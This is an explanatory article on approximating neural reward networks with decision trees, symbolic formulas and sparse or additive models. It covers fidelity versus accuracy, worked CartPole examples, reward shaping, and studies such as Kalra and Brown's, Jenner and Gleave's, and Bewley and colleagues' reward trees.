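# How Faithful Are Trees and Formulas Distilled from Neural Reward Networks?

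## What does it mean to approximate a reward network with a tree or a formula?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores each step of the agent's behaviour. In a video game, the programmer can use the game's own points. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact score for tidying a table or answering a question well, so researchers often train a neural network to produce the number. Such a reward network is hard to inspect because its score depends on a great many learned weights, and reading them does not show which behaviour will score highly.

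Some researchers therefore fit a second, much simpler model to the network's outputs and read that instead. This simpler model, a *surrogate*, may be a small decision tree, a short formula or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Fitting one model to the outputs of another, rather than to the original data, is called *distillation*. A surrogate is a *post-hoc* explanation, made after the network has finished training. A reward can instead be *interpretable by design*, meaning that it is learned in readable form without a neural network.

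Most surrogate work in reinforcement learning concerns the agent's behaviour rather than its reward. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an agent's decision rule, half of them using decision trees. Russell and Santos fit trees to a reward function in 2019, but Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, still listed distilling existing reward networks into trees as future work. There is little evidence on reward surrogates in particular, and much of the argument about them draws on research into classifiers and policies.

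### The basic terms, on a cart with a pole

CartPole is a small, standard practice problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent has to keep the pole up. According to the *Cart Pole* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of such problems, the *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed at which that angle changes. The agent has two possible *actions*, pushing the cart left or right. Each push moves the cart and pole from one state to the next, a step called a *transition*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "push towards the side the pole leans to".

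The reward is +1 for every step until the episode ends, which happens when the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, so here it equals the number of steps the agent lasts, up to a limit of 500. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The designer's intentions affect the result only through the reward at each step, which is why an error in the reward matters so much.

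### Where a reward network comes from

The commonest recipe uses human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The network assigns a reward to every step of both clips. Call the two sums $R_1$ and $R_2$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, then puts the probability that a person prefers clip 1 at

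$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the sums are equal, the probability is 50%; a lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. Their experiments with human raters each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

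The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding 5 to the reward of every step leaves every prediction unchanged when the clips have equal length. A surrogate could therefore differ from its network by a constant and still fit the human choices just as well, and a sensible measure of agreement has to allow for this.

Chatbot developers commonly use the same objective, with a prompt and a response in place of a clip. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting model typically returns a single score, which does not show which feature of the response produced it.

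Researchers can also infer a reward from demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes recordings of a person doing the task and finds a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. It needs a task that people can demonstrate, which rules out, for example, steering a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body. When the true reward is known, researchers can also train the network by regression on transitions labelled with the correct rewards. This would be pointless in an application, but it is useful in experiments because researchers can check the network against the true reward.

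Even a reward network trained by regression on correct rewards can learn a rule that differs from the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained one in a small grid world where the agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network's output closely matched the true reward on the kind of transitions it had trained on. But when the researchers measured how sensitive the output was to each pixel, they found that it depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. They guessed that the network computed something like "0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1", which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. They tested this with pictures made by hand. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal block, although the agent had reached nothing, and negative when they added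 many blocks.

### What the readable model looks like

Suppose someone wants a readable model of a CartPole reward. In the variant Kalra and Brown used, every episode runs for 200 steps, and the reward at each step is 1 if the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12° of upright, and 0 otherwise.

A regression tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each state and gives the same number to all states that end up in the same leaf. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a tree of three leaves. If the state is below 0.5, the reward is −1; if not, the reward is 0 for an action below 0.6 and 1 for any other. Each test compares one input with one threshold, so the leaves divide the input space into boxes. For CartPole, a tree on the raw position and angle needs four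 tests and five leaves, because each limit has a left and a right side. A tree on the absolute distance and absolute tilt needs only two tests. It checks whether the tilt is over 12°, then whether the distance is over 2.4, and gives a reward of 0 if either is true and 1 otherwise.

For a formula, the usual tool is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression fixes the shape of the equation and fits its constants. Symbolic regression, as *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025) defines it, treats the shape as unknown too and searches through expressions built from inputs, constants and basic operators. On CartPole it might arrive at

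$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{angle}}{12}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{position}}{2.4}\right)^2$$

The formula is compact and includes both limits, but it is wrong near the corners because its region of positive reward is an ellipse and the true one is a rectangle. At a tilt of 10° and a distance of 2 units, both within bounds, it gives −0.39 where the true reward is 1.

A sparse linear model is a weighted sum with a cap on how many inputs may have a non-zero weight. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the cap into the fitting problem as a constraint. With a cap of one input, a CartPole surrogate could be 1 − tilt/24, where tilt is the pole's absolute angle in degrees. It falls from 1 for an upright pole to 0.5 at the 12° limit. This surrogate leaves out the cart's position, even if the reward depends on it. Using the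 signed angle instead of tilt would do worse, because leaning left and leaning right are equally bad, and a straight line cannot lower the reward equally on both sides.

All three are readable because they are small. Kalra and Brown could read a tree with three tests at a glance, but they found it hard to say how a depth-four tree, with 15 tests and 16 leaves, sorted its inputs.

### Two gaps

There are three functions to keep apart here. Write *h* for the reward people actually want, *N* for what the network computes and *g* for what the surrogate computes. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, sets out the same trio for readable models in general and defines two scores, each on a stated set of test inputs:

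- fidelity of *g* = 1 − the average loss between *g* and *N*
- accuracy of *g* = 1 − the average loss between *g* and *h*

The loss can be any measure of disagreement that ranges from 0 to 1. The numbers in the table below are invented. The network's output depends on the pole's tilt but not on the track, and the surrogate is a tree with a single test, which checks whether the tilt is over 12°.

| State | Wanted (*h*) | Network (*N*) | Tree (*g*) |
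|---|---|---|---|
| Cart at the centre, pole tilted 2° | 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Cart at the centre, pole tilted 20° | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cart 3 units from the centre, pole tilted 2° | 0 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

With the absolute difference as the loss, the tree has a fidelity of 0.99 but an accuracy of 0.66, because it closely matches an inaccurate network. Adding a test on position, so that the tree gives 0 in the last row, raises accuracy to 0.97 and lowers fidelity to 0.68. Wherever the network is wrong, a change to the surrogate can bring it closer to the network or to the truth, but not both. Bewley calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and credits the argument to a 2004 paper by Zhou.

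The invented network is modelled on a failure that Kalra and Brown produced in a real experiment. They generated CartPole episodes with a random policy and labelled pairs of them automatically by the true reward. Under random pushes the pole falls long before the cart reaches the end of the track, so the comparisons contained almost no information about the track limit. From this data they trained a neural reward network and, separately, a reward tree. Agents trained on either did fairly well when the cart started near the centre. They stayed within bounds for an average of 156 steps out of 200 with the network, and 191 or 200 with the tree, depending on how Kalra and Brown read off its output. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, the averages fell to 21 for the network and 8 or 9 for the tree, while an agent trained on the true reward averaged 172.

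Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because the ordinary test does not reveal it. They could see the problem in the tree before training any agent, since its splits mostly used the angle and none captured the track limit. They could see it in the network only after training an agent and moving the starting point. However, they learned the tree directly from the preferences rather than distilling it from the network, so the experiment leaves open whether a distilled tree would have exposed the network's problem.

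Fidelity is also much easier to measure than accuracy, because anyone who has the network can query it on as many states as they like. Measuring accuracy requires *h*, and Bewley and Lecue assume that people cannot write *h* down or even give a single episode an absolute score; they can only say which of two episodes is better. Researchers are therefore more likely to have a fidelity score, but even a high one doesn't measure the gap between *N* and *h*.

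### Auditing the network or replacing it

Which gap matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Someone who plans to keep using the network and wants to find its faults is *auditing* it. For auditing, fidelity is the right standard, and accuracy is misleading. Bewley even calls it a bad result when a surrogate generalises better than its network, since it may hide the network's limitations. For example, an auditor who read the improved tree above would wrongly conclude that the network respects the track limit.

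Real surrogates can drift this way without anyone intending it. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented an early and influential method that grows a tree by querying a trained network. The networks were classifiers, not reward models, but the paper reported each tree's agreement with its network separately from its accuracy. On a heart-disease data set, the tree matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and the correct diagnosis on 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree matched the network on 85.7% of test cases and the correct labels on 87.6%. The DNA tree is the better classifier of the two, but it is less useful for auditing its network.

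Michaud and colleagues doubt that a simplified model is suitable for audits. They examined their networks directly because a reward function may contain faults that the simplified version leaves out. In a separate study, He and colleagues also test explanations against the network itself. They train a language model to describe what a chatbot's reward model favours, then rewrite responses to add or remove the described behaviour and check whether the score moves as predicted. For one reward model, the share of descriptions that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48% with training on this feedback, so about half of the plausible descriptions still failed.

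The other use is to *replace* the network and train the agent on the surrogate, so that people can read and correct the training signal. Here the surrogate needs to be accurate, whether or not it matches the network. But *h* is usually unavailable in practice, so a developer will be tempted to report fidelity instead. In the CartPole case, high fidelity would make a tree with the same blind spot as the network look acceptable.

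Training on the surrogate instead of the network also changes which inputs matter, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the surrogate scores highly, however rare it was before. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for language models. Its surrogate is an automatic judge that stands in for human reviewers, not a readable model, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time, a bad answer deserves −1 and a good one 0, and the judge mistakenly gives bad answers +1. On the model's original outputs the judge looks accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.04. In the paper's formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1, where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. At β = 10, bad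 answers go from 1% of the output to 99.6%.

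## How is a reward network turned into a readable surrogate?

People build surrogates in much the same way whether they want to audit a reward network or replace it. They collect inputs, record the network's output on each one, fit a small model to these pairs, simplify it, and report the error at each size.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a policy network into decision trees. The network was trained on MountainCar, a practice problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They ran the trained network for 1,500 episodes and recorded each state with the action the network chose. After balancing the data across the three possible actions, they had 167,085 examples, to which they fitted trees of depths 2 to 9. For each depth, they reported how often the tree and the network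 chose the same action, the return the tree earned, and its number of parameters.

Distilling a reward network takes the same steps, but the network scores transitions instead of choosing actions. The sample therefore contains states, actions and next states, and the surrogate has to reproduce a numerical score.

### Choosing the inputs and the target

The surrogate can be expected to agree with the network only on inputs like those in the sample. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) drew its states at random from the replay buffer, the stored experience that the agent had learned from. A sample can also be too narrow to fit some surrogates. *ReShap* (2026), which fits trees and linear models to game-playing policies, has no logistic-regression surrogate for one type of agent in two Atari games because the recorded play contained fewer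 than two different actions.

A narrow sample would be harder to notice with a reward network. For example, a tree fitted to CartPole states from random pushes will probably leave out the cart's position, even if the network responds to it. The builder can also invent inputs, since the network outputs a score for any input. But many invented inputs could never occur, such as a next state that does not follow from the current one, and the tree then uses leaves to fit them. The builder can also refit the surrogate on the states an agent reaches after training on it.

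Querying costs one pass through the network per input, so samples can be large and the labels carry no human error. The builder still has to decide what the surrogate should reproduce:

- Raw rewards give the most information, because every transition supplies a number. Fitting means minimising the average of $(g - N)^2$.
- Returns are looser. If the surrogate is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next, the sum over the clip is still right, so a surrogate can match returns well and still put the reward in the wrong place.
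- Pairwise preferences are looser again. The builder fits the surrogate to the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the network's rewards imply, so a constant error at every step costs nothing.

### Regression trees

The standard way to grow a tree is the CART rule, named after *classification and regression trees*, a method from 1984. It tries every threshold on every input and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error when each side predicts its own average:

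$$\sum_{i \in \text{left}} (N_i - \bar N_{\text{left}})^2 + \sum_{i \in \text{right}} (N_i - \bar N_{\text{right}})^2$$

Suppose a network gives five CartPole states, with tilts of 2°, 5°, 9°, 14° and 20°, the rewards 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.03. These numbers are invented. Without any split the squared error is 0.922. CART would try the midpoints between neighbouring states:

| Split at a tilt of | Remaining squared error |
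|---|---|
| 3.5° | 0.741 |
| 7° | 0.478 |
| 11.5° | 0.003 |
| 17° | 0.544 |

The tree splits at 11.5°, and its two leaves predict 0.93 and 0.055. The network itself may switch anywhere between 9° and 14°. The tree's exact threshold depends on where the samples happened to fall, so an auditor shouldn't read much into it.

CART then repeats the search inside each half and never revisits an earlier split. This makes it fast, but it can miss a rule that needs two inputs at once. For example, if a network rewards the cart and the pole for being on the same side, splitting on either input alone doesn't reduce the error much. A far more thorough search is possible when the trees are very small. For text classifiers, *J-Miner* (2026) considers logical trees with at most five leaves, built from sixteen yes-or-no concepts. On tasks with two classes, it keeps the tree that agrees most often with the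 original classifier.

Pruning removes splits that reduce the error too little. A common version adds a penalty α for every leaf. In the example, the first split reduced the error by 0.919 and splitting the upright states again would reduce it by 0.00135, so with α = 0.01 pruning keeps only the first split. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which works on policies, measures size by the number of leaves because that count stays the same when the same function is written differently. It also records the performance after every pruning step, so the reader can see how much performance each simplification lost.

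A tree may have to be large to match the network well. Although MountainCar has only two inputs, Dahlin and colleagues' ordinary trees needed depth 7 to match the network's return. By their count, the depth-7 tree has 330 adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 1,419, but a tree of that depth can contain as many as 127 tests, more than most people could keep track of.

A *soft* tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. At node *i* an input **x** goes right with probability

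$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, **w** and *b* are learned, and β sets how sharp the test is. The output averages all the leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it trains a neural network. But every leaf contributes to every answer, so nobody can follow a single path. To get a readable tree, the builder *hardens* it by sending each input down the likelier branch.

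Hardening changes the tree's output, most of all near the thresholds. For example, a soft tree with one test at a tilt of 12°, β = 0.5, and a reward of 1 on the upright side and 0 on the other gives 0.62 at 11°, where the hardened tree gives 1. At 20° the soft tree gives 0.02 and the hardened tree gives 0. A larger β narrows the gap. The difference matters in practice, since Kalra and Brown's hardened reward trees worked well in simple tasks but seemed to train worse agents in more complex ones. A hardened test still weighs all the inputs together, which is readable with CartPole's four numbers but much less so with the pixels of an image.

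### Formulas

Symbolic regression treats a formula as a different kind of tree, with operators such as + or log at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) presents PySR, an open-source tool that several of the studies here use. PySR maintains several populations of candidate formulas. It mutates formulas, for example by swapping an operator, and crosses pairs by exchanging parts. It also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants, and it keeps formulas that fit well for the next round.

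The search returns a list with the best formula found at each level of complexity, and drops any formula that is longer than another without being more accurate. People call this list the Pareto front. Suppose a network gives rewards of 1.00, 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06 at tilts *t* of 0°, 6°, 12° and 18°. Its front might include these entries, where size counts every operator, input and constant:

| Size | Formula | Mean squared error |
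|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 1.114 − 0.054*t* | 0.011 |
| 6 | 1 − 0.003*t*² | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 / (1 + e^((*t* − 12)/2.2)) | below 0.0001 |

Someone must then choose among the candidate formulas. PySR has a built-in rule that weighs accuracy against complexity. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which distils learned training algorithms rather than rewards, found that the most accurate formula consistently gave better results than the one this rule picked. The choice is less obvious for an auditor, because an accurate formula can be too long to read. The choice of operators also affects complexity. *Worrisome Properties* allowed only addition, multiplication and division, after a trial with functions such as tanh gave comparable returns but more complex formulas.

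Reporting only the best formula also leaves out how many others would have done nearly as well. In *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning*, Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues (2026) object to returning a single formula and instead sample many, in proportion to how probable each is given the data. They are concerned with scarce and noisy data, which a builder who can query the reward network without limit doesn't have. But the builder's sample can still leave out whole regions of the input space, and two formulas that agree on the sample may use different input variables.

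The closest formula-based work on rewards is *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an undated paper that starts from tables of states and rewards and not from a trained reward network. Its search tool returns a front, and a person picks from the three most accurate formulas and may edit the choice. In a maze where the reward was minus the distance to the goal, the method recovered that exactly. When the reward was $e^{-\text{distance}}$ it did not, and returned

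$$0.1\, e^{\cos(x_0 - x_2) + \cos(x_1 - x_3)}$$

where $(x_0, x_1)$ is the agent's position and $(x_2, x_3)$ the goal's. On a million random inputs most of the errors were close to zero, and agents learned faster from this formula than from the true reward. However, cosines repeat. An agent 6.28 units from the goal along one axis gets the same 0.74 as an agent standing on it, while the true reward there is 0.002. Anyone who knows what a cosine looks like can see this in the formula before training anything, which is a fair argument for formulas. The average error gives no hint of it.

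A newer method uses Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs. An ordinary network learns the weights between neurons and applies the same fixed curve at each one, while a KAN learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results at each node. Since every curve has a single input, a person can plot it and look for a matching formula, such as a sine or a square. A builder could therefore fit a small KAN to a reward network's outputs and replace each curve with a formula. So far, published work has used KANs for other purposes. For instance, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) trains a KAN as a policy and extracts formulas from it.

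*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) explains that converting a KAN into a formula often fails because the learned curves may match no familiar function, and the usual method converts each curve without regard to the others. The paper scores a KAN by its *symbolic fidelity*, the share of its active curves that a short expression can approximate within a set tolerance. This score does not measure how closely a surrogate agrees with its network. A standard KAN trained on sin(*x*)/*x* predicted accurately but scored 0%. The paper's own version, which gives each connection a set of simple functions during training and penalises the number in use, scored 100%. The paper also warns that even a network with a perfect score can produce an unwieldy formula when its curves are combined into one expression.

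### Weighted sums and additive models

A sparse linear surrogate is the easiest of the three to fit badly, because it can only express straight lines. An *additive* model relaxes this by giving each input its own curve:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

A reader can plot the curves one at a time. A KAN with a single layer and one output has exactly this form.

An additive model cannot express a condition on two inputs together, and the CartPole reward is such a condition because the pole must be upright *and* the cart within bounds. There are four combinations of pole up or down and cart in or out of bounds. The reward should be 1 when both are fine and 0 in the other three cases. In any additive model, the rewards for "both fine" and "neither fine" must have the same sum as the rewards for the two mixed cases. Here those sums should be 1 and 0, so the model must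 be wrong by at least 0.25 in some case. The best compromise gives 0.75 when both are fine, 0.25 in each mixed case and −0.25 when neither is.

For chatbots, the input is text, so there are no ready-made quantities to weigh. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, get them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their reward is a weighted sum of those features. They build this sum into the reward model and train the model on preferences, so it replaces an ordinary reward network rather than approximating one.

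### Simplifying the reward before fitting

Rewards have a property that classifiers lack, which is that very different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this to make a reward simpler before anyone looks at it. They apply *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* to

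$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode, the added terms cancel, except the one for the starting state. The agent does not control where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the rules of the environment.

For example, a corridor might have three squares, A, B and the goal, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the shaping potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal. After shaping, moving from A to B earns 1.1, moving back earns −0.8, staying put earns 0.2 at A and 0.1 at B, and entering the goal earns 2. The best route from A now has a return of 2.9 instead of 0.9, and every other route from A also gains 2. A tree needs five leaves to reproduce the shaped reward, but only one test and two leaves to reproduce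 the original. Learned rewards may well contain this kind of shaping, because human raters tend to reward progress as well as success.

Jenner and Gleave run the process in reverse. They treat the reward network as a black box, represent Φ by a table or a small neural network, and adjust it by gradient descent until the reward has the lowest possible cost. One cost favours *sparse* rewards and the other favours *smooth* ones:

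$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t)\big] \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and *f*(*x*) is either |*x*| or log(1 + |*x*|). With a low sparse cost the reader has few non-zero rewards to look at, and with a low smooth cost the reader can follow a trend. Any Φ at all gives an equivalent reward, so a badly trained one produces a messier picture but not a false one.

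They tested this on 10×10 grids, where a plot can show the reward of every possible transition. One grid had a single rewarded square and another had a rewarded diagonal path. They disguised each reward with shaping based on the distance to the goal, on the negative of that distance, and on random numbers. In every case the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Rewards learned from data were harder to make readable. On the grids, Jenner and Gleave learned a table with a separate reward for every transition. When they learned it from simulated preferences, simplifying made the goal somewhat more visible, but the result was still noisy and hard to understand. Rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. On a version of MountainCar, they trained small neural networks, and simplifying made the reward curves clearly cleaner but left some noise. They think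 this noise probably reflects real errors in the network, because the method completely removed simple artificial shaping on the same task.

They plot the simplified reward but don't fit a tree or formula to it. Fitting one seems a natural next step, though the builder would have to score the surrogate against the simplified reward, which differs from the network's raw output almost everywhere. They also point out that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn. A real training run may therefore produce different behaviour under two rewards that are equivalent in theory.

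### Why an exact copy is usually out of reach

Jenner and Gleave note that a simple model fitted to a whole reward function will usually not be equivalent to it. For trees, this is because a tree with ten leaves can output only ten different numbers, while a network's output normally varies continuously.

A tree can also need an enormous number of leaves to approximate a network closely. If a network has learned to add four inputs, each between 0 and 1, a tree needs at least 40⁴ leaves, about 2.6 million, to stay within 0.05 of the sum everywhere. Each leaf gives one number for its whole box, so the sum can vary by at most 0.1 across the box. The box's four sides therefore add up to at most 0.1, and its volume is at most 0.025⁴. A linear model with four weights copies the network exactly. On the CartPole reward, however, a small tree is exact and a linear model fits very poorly. A poor fit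 may therefore mean only that the builder chose the wrong model family.

Finding the best simple model can take a lot of computation, even for a fixed sample. Vidal and Ferry report that choosing the best few inputs for a linear model is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets to consider, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. Vidal and Ferry also list exact pruning as NP-hard in general, along with verifying that a network's output is stable under small changes to its input. Proving that a surrogate stays close to its network on *every* input is a similar problem.

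These results concern the worst case, and problems in practice have been easier to solve. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, and a 2026 method handles sparse regression with thousands of samples and up to 100,000 inputs. CART and PySR need less computation because they don't guarantee the best answer. When a surrogate from either fits badly, the builder can't tell whether no small model would fit well or the search missed one that would.

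### What people have tried on reward models

Very little of this work has involved an actual reward model. Russell and Santos (2019) appear to have published the only case of a readable model fitted to a whole reward function's outputs. According to Jenner and Gleave, Russell and Santos used a simple global model to see which inputs mattered, and also used LIME, which fits a simple model around one input at a time. Kalra and Brown proposed distilling reward networks into trees, especially networks known to cause unintended behaviour, but no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

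The closest example is a set of trees that Min Li published in January 2025 with RLHFlow, an open-source project on reward modelling. Li wanted to know what language models look for when they judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Li used response pairs from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li showed 2,448 pairs to 34 language models in both orders and counted only the preferences that stayed the same when the order changed. Thirteen of the models were consistent on fewer than half the pairs, and Li dropped any model that was consistent on fewer than 20%.

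For each remaining judge, Li fitted a tree of depth 3 that predicts which of two responses the judge prefers. Its inputs are the differences between the two responses' human ratings on five attributes. Li chose splits as in CART, but used log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, instead of squared error. Each leaf gives the share of its pairs in which the judge preferred the first response. The trees for human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4o look alike, with helpfulness at the top, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has verbosity at the top. Li also refitted every tree 100 times on reshuffled data and averaged the importance of each attribute. The models that agreed least with people again relied heavily on verbosity.

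This is useful evidence about the judges, but it is weaker than the diagrams suggest. Li's text gives no figure for how often each tree reproduces its judge's choices, and the trees leave out every pair on which the judge's choices were inconsistent. The trees also include only the attributes that annotators rated. If a judge favours bulleted lists, and annotators rate such responses as more verbose, the tree will show a preference for verbosity. He et al. make the more general objection that a fixed list of attributes cannot reveal a scoring habit missing from it.

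Li then built a reward model on the same plan. Li took an existing reward network with 27 billion parameters, retrained only its last layer to predict the five ratings, and fitted a depth-3 tree to the differences between the predicted ratings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the new model scored 95.4 and the original network 94.3. But Li fitted the tree to human preferences, not to the original network's scores, so it is a replacement rather than a surrogate. The tree has at most seven tests, which are readable, but the five numbers they test still come from the network. The top of the tree separates helpfulness differences as small as 0.03 on the 0-to-4 scale, far finer than any annotator's rating.

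A tree on differences can also produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a tree picks the more helpful response if the helpfulness gap is above 1, and otherwise picks the more correct one. If three responses have helpfulness scores of 2, 1 and 0 and correctness scores of 0, 1 and 2, the tree picks the second over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. A reward network can't produce such a cycle because it gives each response a single score. To use the tree as a training reward, a developer would first have to convert its choices into scores, and no set of scores would agree with all three choices.

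## Why not learn a readable reward from the start?

A developer who intends to train the agent on a readable reward has no obvious need for the network. Researchers can fit a tree, a formula or a weighted sum directly to human comparisons or demonstrations. The agent then optimises the function that people read, so the surrogate *g* and the network *N* are the same function and there is no fidelity gap. The gap to *h*, the reward people want, remains. If a CartPole tree learned this way has no test on the cart's position, the training signal ignores the position, and someone can add the test before training an agent.

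### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin wrote about classifiers in courts and hospitals, but most of the reasoning carries over to rewards. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because if a simple model matched the original perfectly, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

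A distilled model can also match a network's outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model can depend on race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation. *DT-PBO* (2025), which grows trees directly from pairwise comparisons, avoids post-hoc explanations of preference models for the same reason.

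Even if explanations must be wrong, as Rudin claims, they can still be accurate enough to use. A surrogate within 0.01 of its network on every transition would not match it exactly, but it would be good enough for almost any audit. But builders can rarely establish such a bound, because they compare the two models only on a sample.

Rudin's advice also doesn't help if the network already exists. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on a reward network and someone wants to know what that network rewarded. A new tree fitted to the same human preferences would show what reward those preferences support, but the network may have computed a different one.

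Another reply is that the network may perform better, though Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful, named features. For predicting rearrest, a model with three rules on age and past crimes was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more by reading the models and fixing the data.

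CartPole's four numbers are data of this kind, but a game screen or a chatbot's answer is not. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, but argues that designers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. How much performance we lose by using a readable reward is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the input.

### Reward trees for flying an aircraft

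In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured this disadvantage on three flight simulator tasks. In Follow, the agent turns its jet to fly in formation with another. In Chase, it maintains its distance and line of sight to the other jet, which turns at random. In Land, it approaches a runway with the other jet as a reference. The tasks have many numerical features but no pixels.

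They refined the reward-tree method of Bewley and Lecue, which works in stages:

1. Give every flight a score, so that the differences in score fit the recorded preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Spread each flight's score evenly over its steps.
3. Set each leaf's reward to the average of these per-step scores over all the steps that fall in the leaf.
4. Add splits one at a time, then prune.

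For example, suppose two flights of 20 steps have scores of −10 and −2, or −0.5 and −0.1 per step. If a leaf contains 15 steps from the first and 5 from the second, its reward is (15 × −0.5 + 5 × −0.1) / 20 = −0.4. The method relies on bad states appearing more often in bad flights, because it doesn't identify which step made a flight bad. But anyone can trace a leaf's reward back to particular flights and to the comparisons that gave them their scores.

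Bewley and colleagues tried two rules for choosing splits. One was the CART rule, applied to the scores. The other picked whichever split most reduced the number of preferences the tree predicted wrongly. A program with a known reward function supplied 1,000 preferences over 200 flights, and they repeated each experiment ten times. They then measured how much return agents lost compared with an agent that used the true reward. On their scale, 0 means no loss, 1 means no better than random behaviour, and a negative number means that the learned reward did better than the true one. These are the medians:

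| Task | Neural network | Tree, split on wrong preferences | Tree, split by CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The network outperformed the trees on every task, but the better trees came fairly close with only about 20 leaves. The gap was widest on Follow, where the true reward is a simple linear function. This is expected, since a tree needs many leaves to reproduce a sum. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, though they have only three tasks and call for more experiments.

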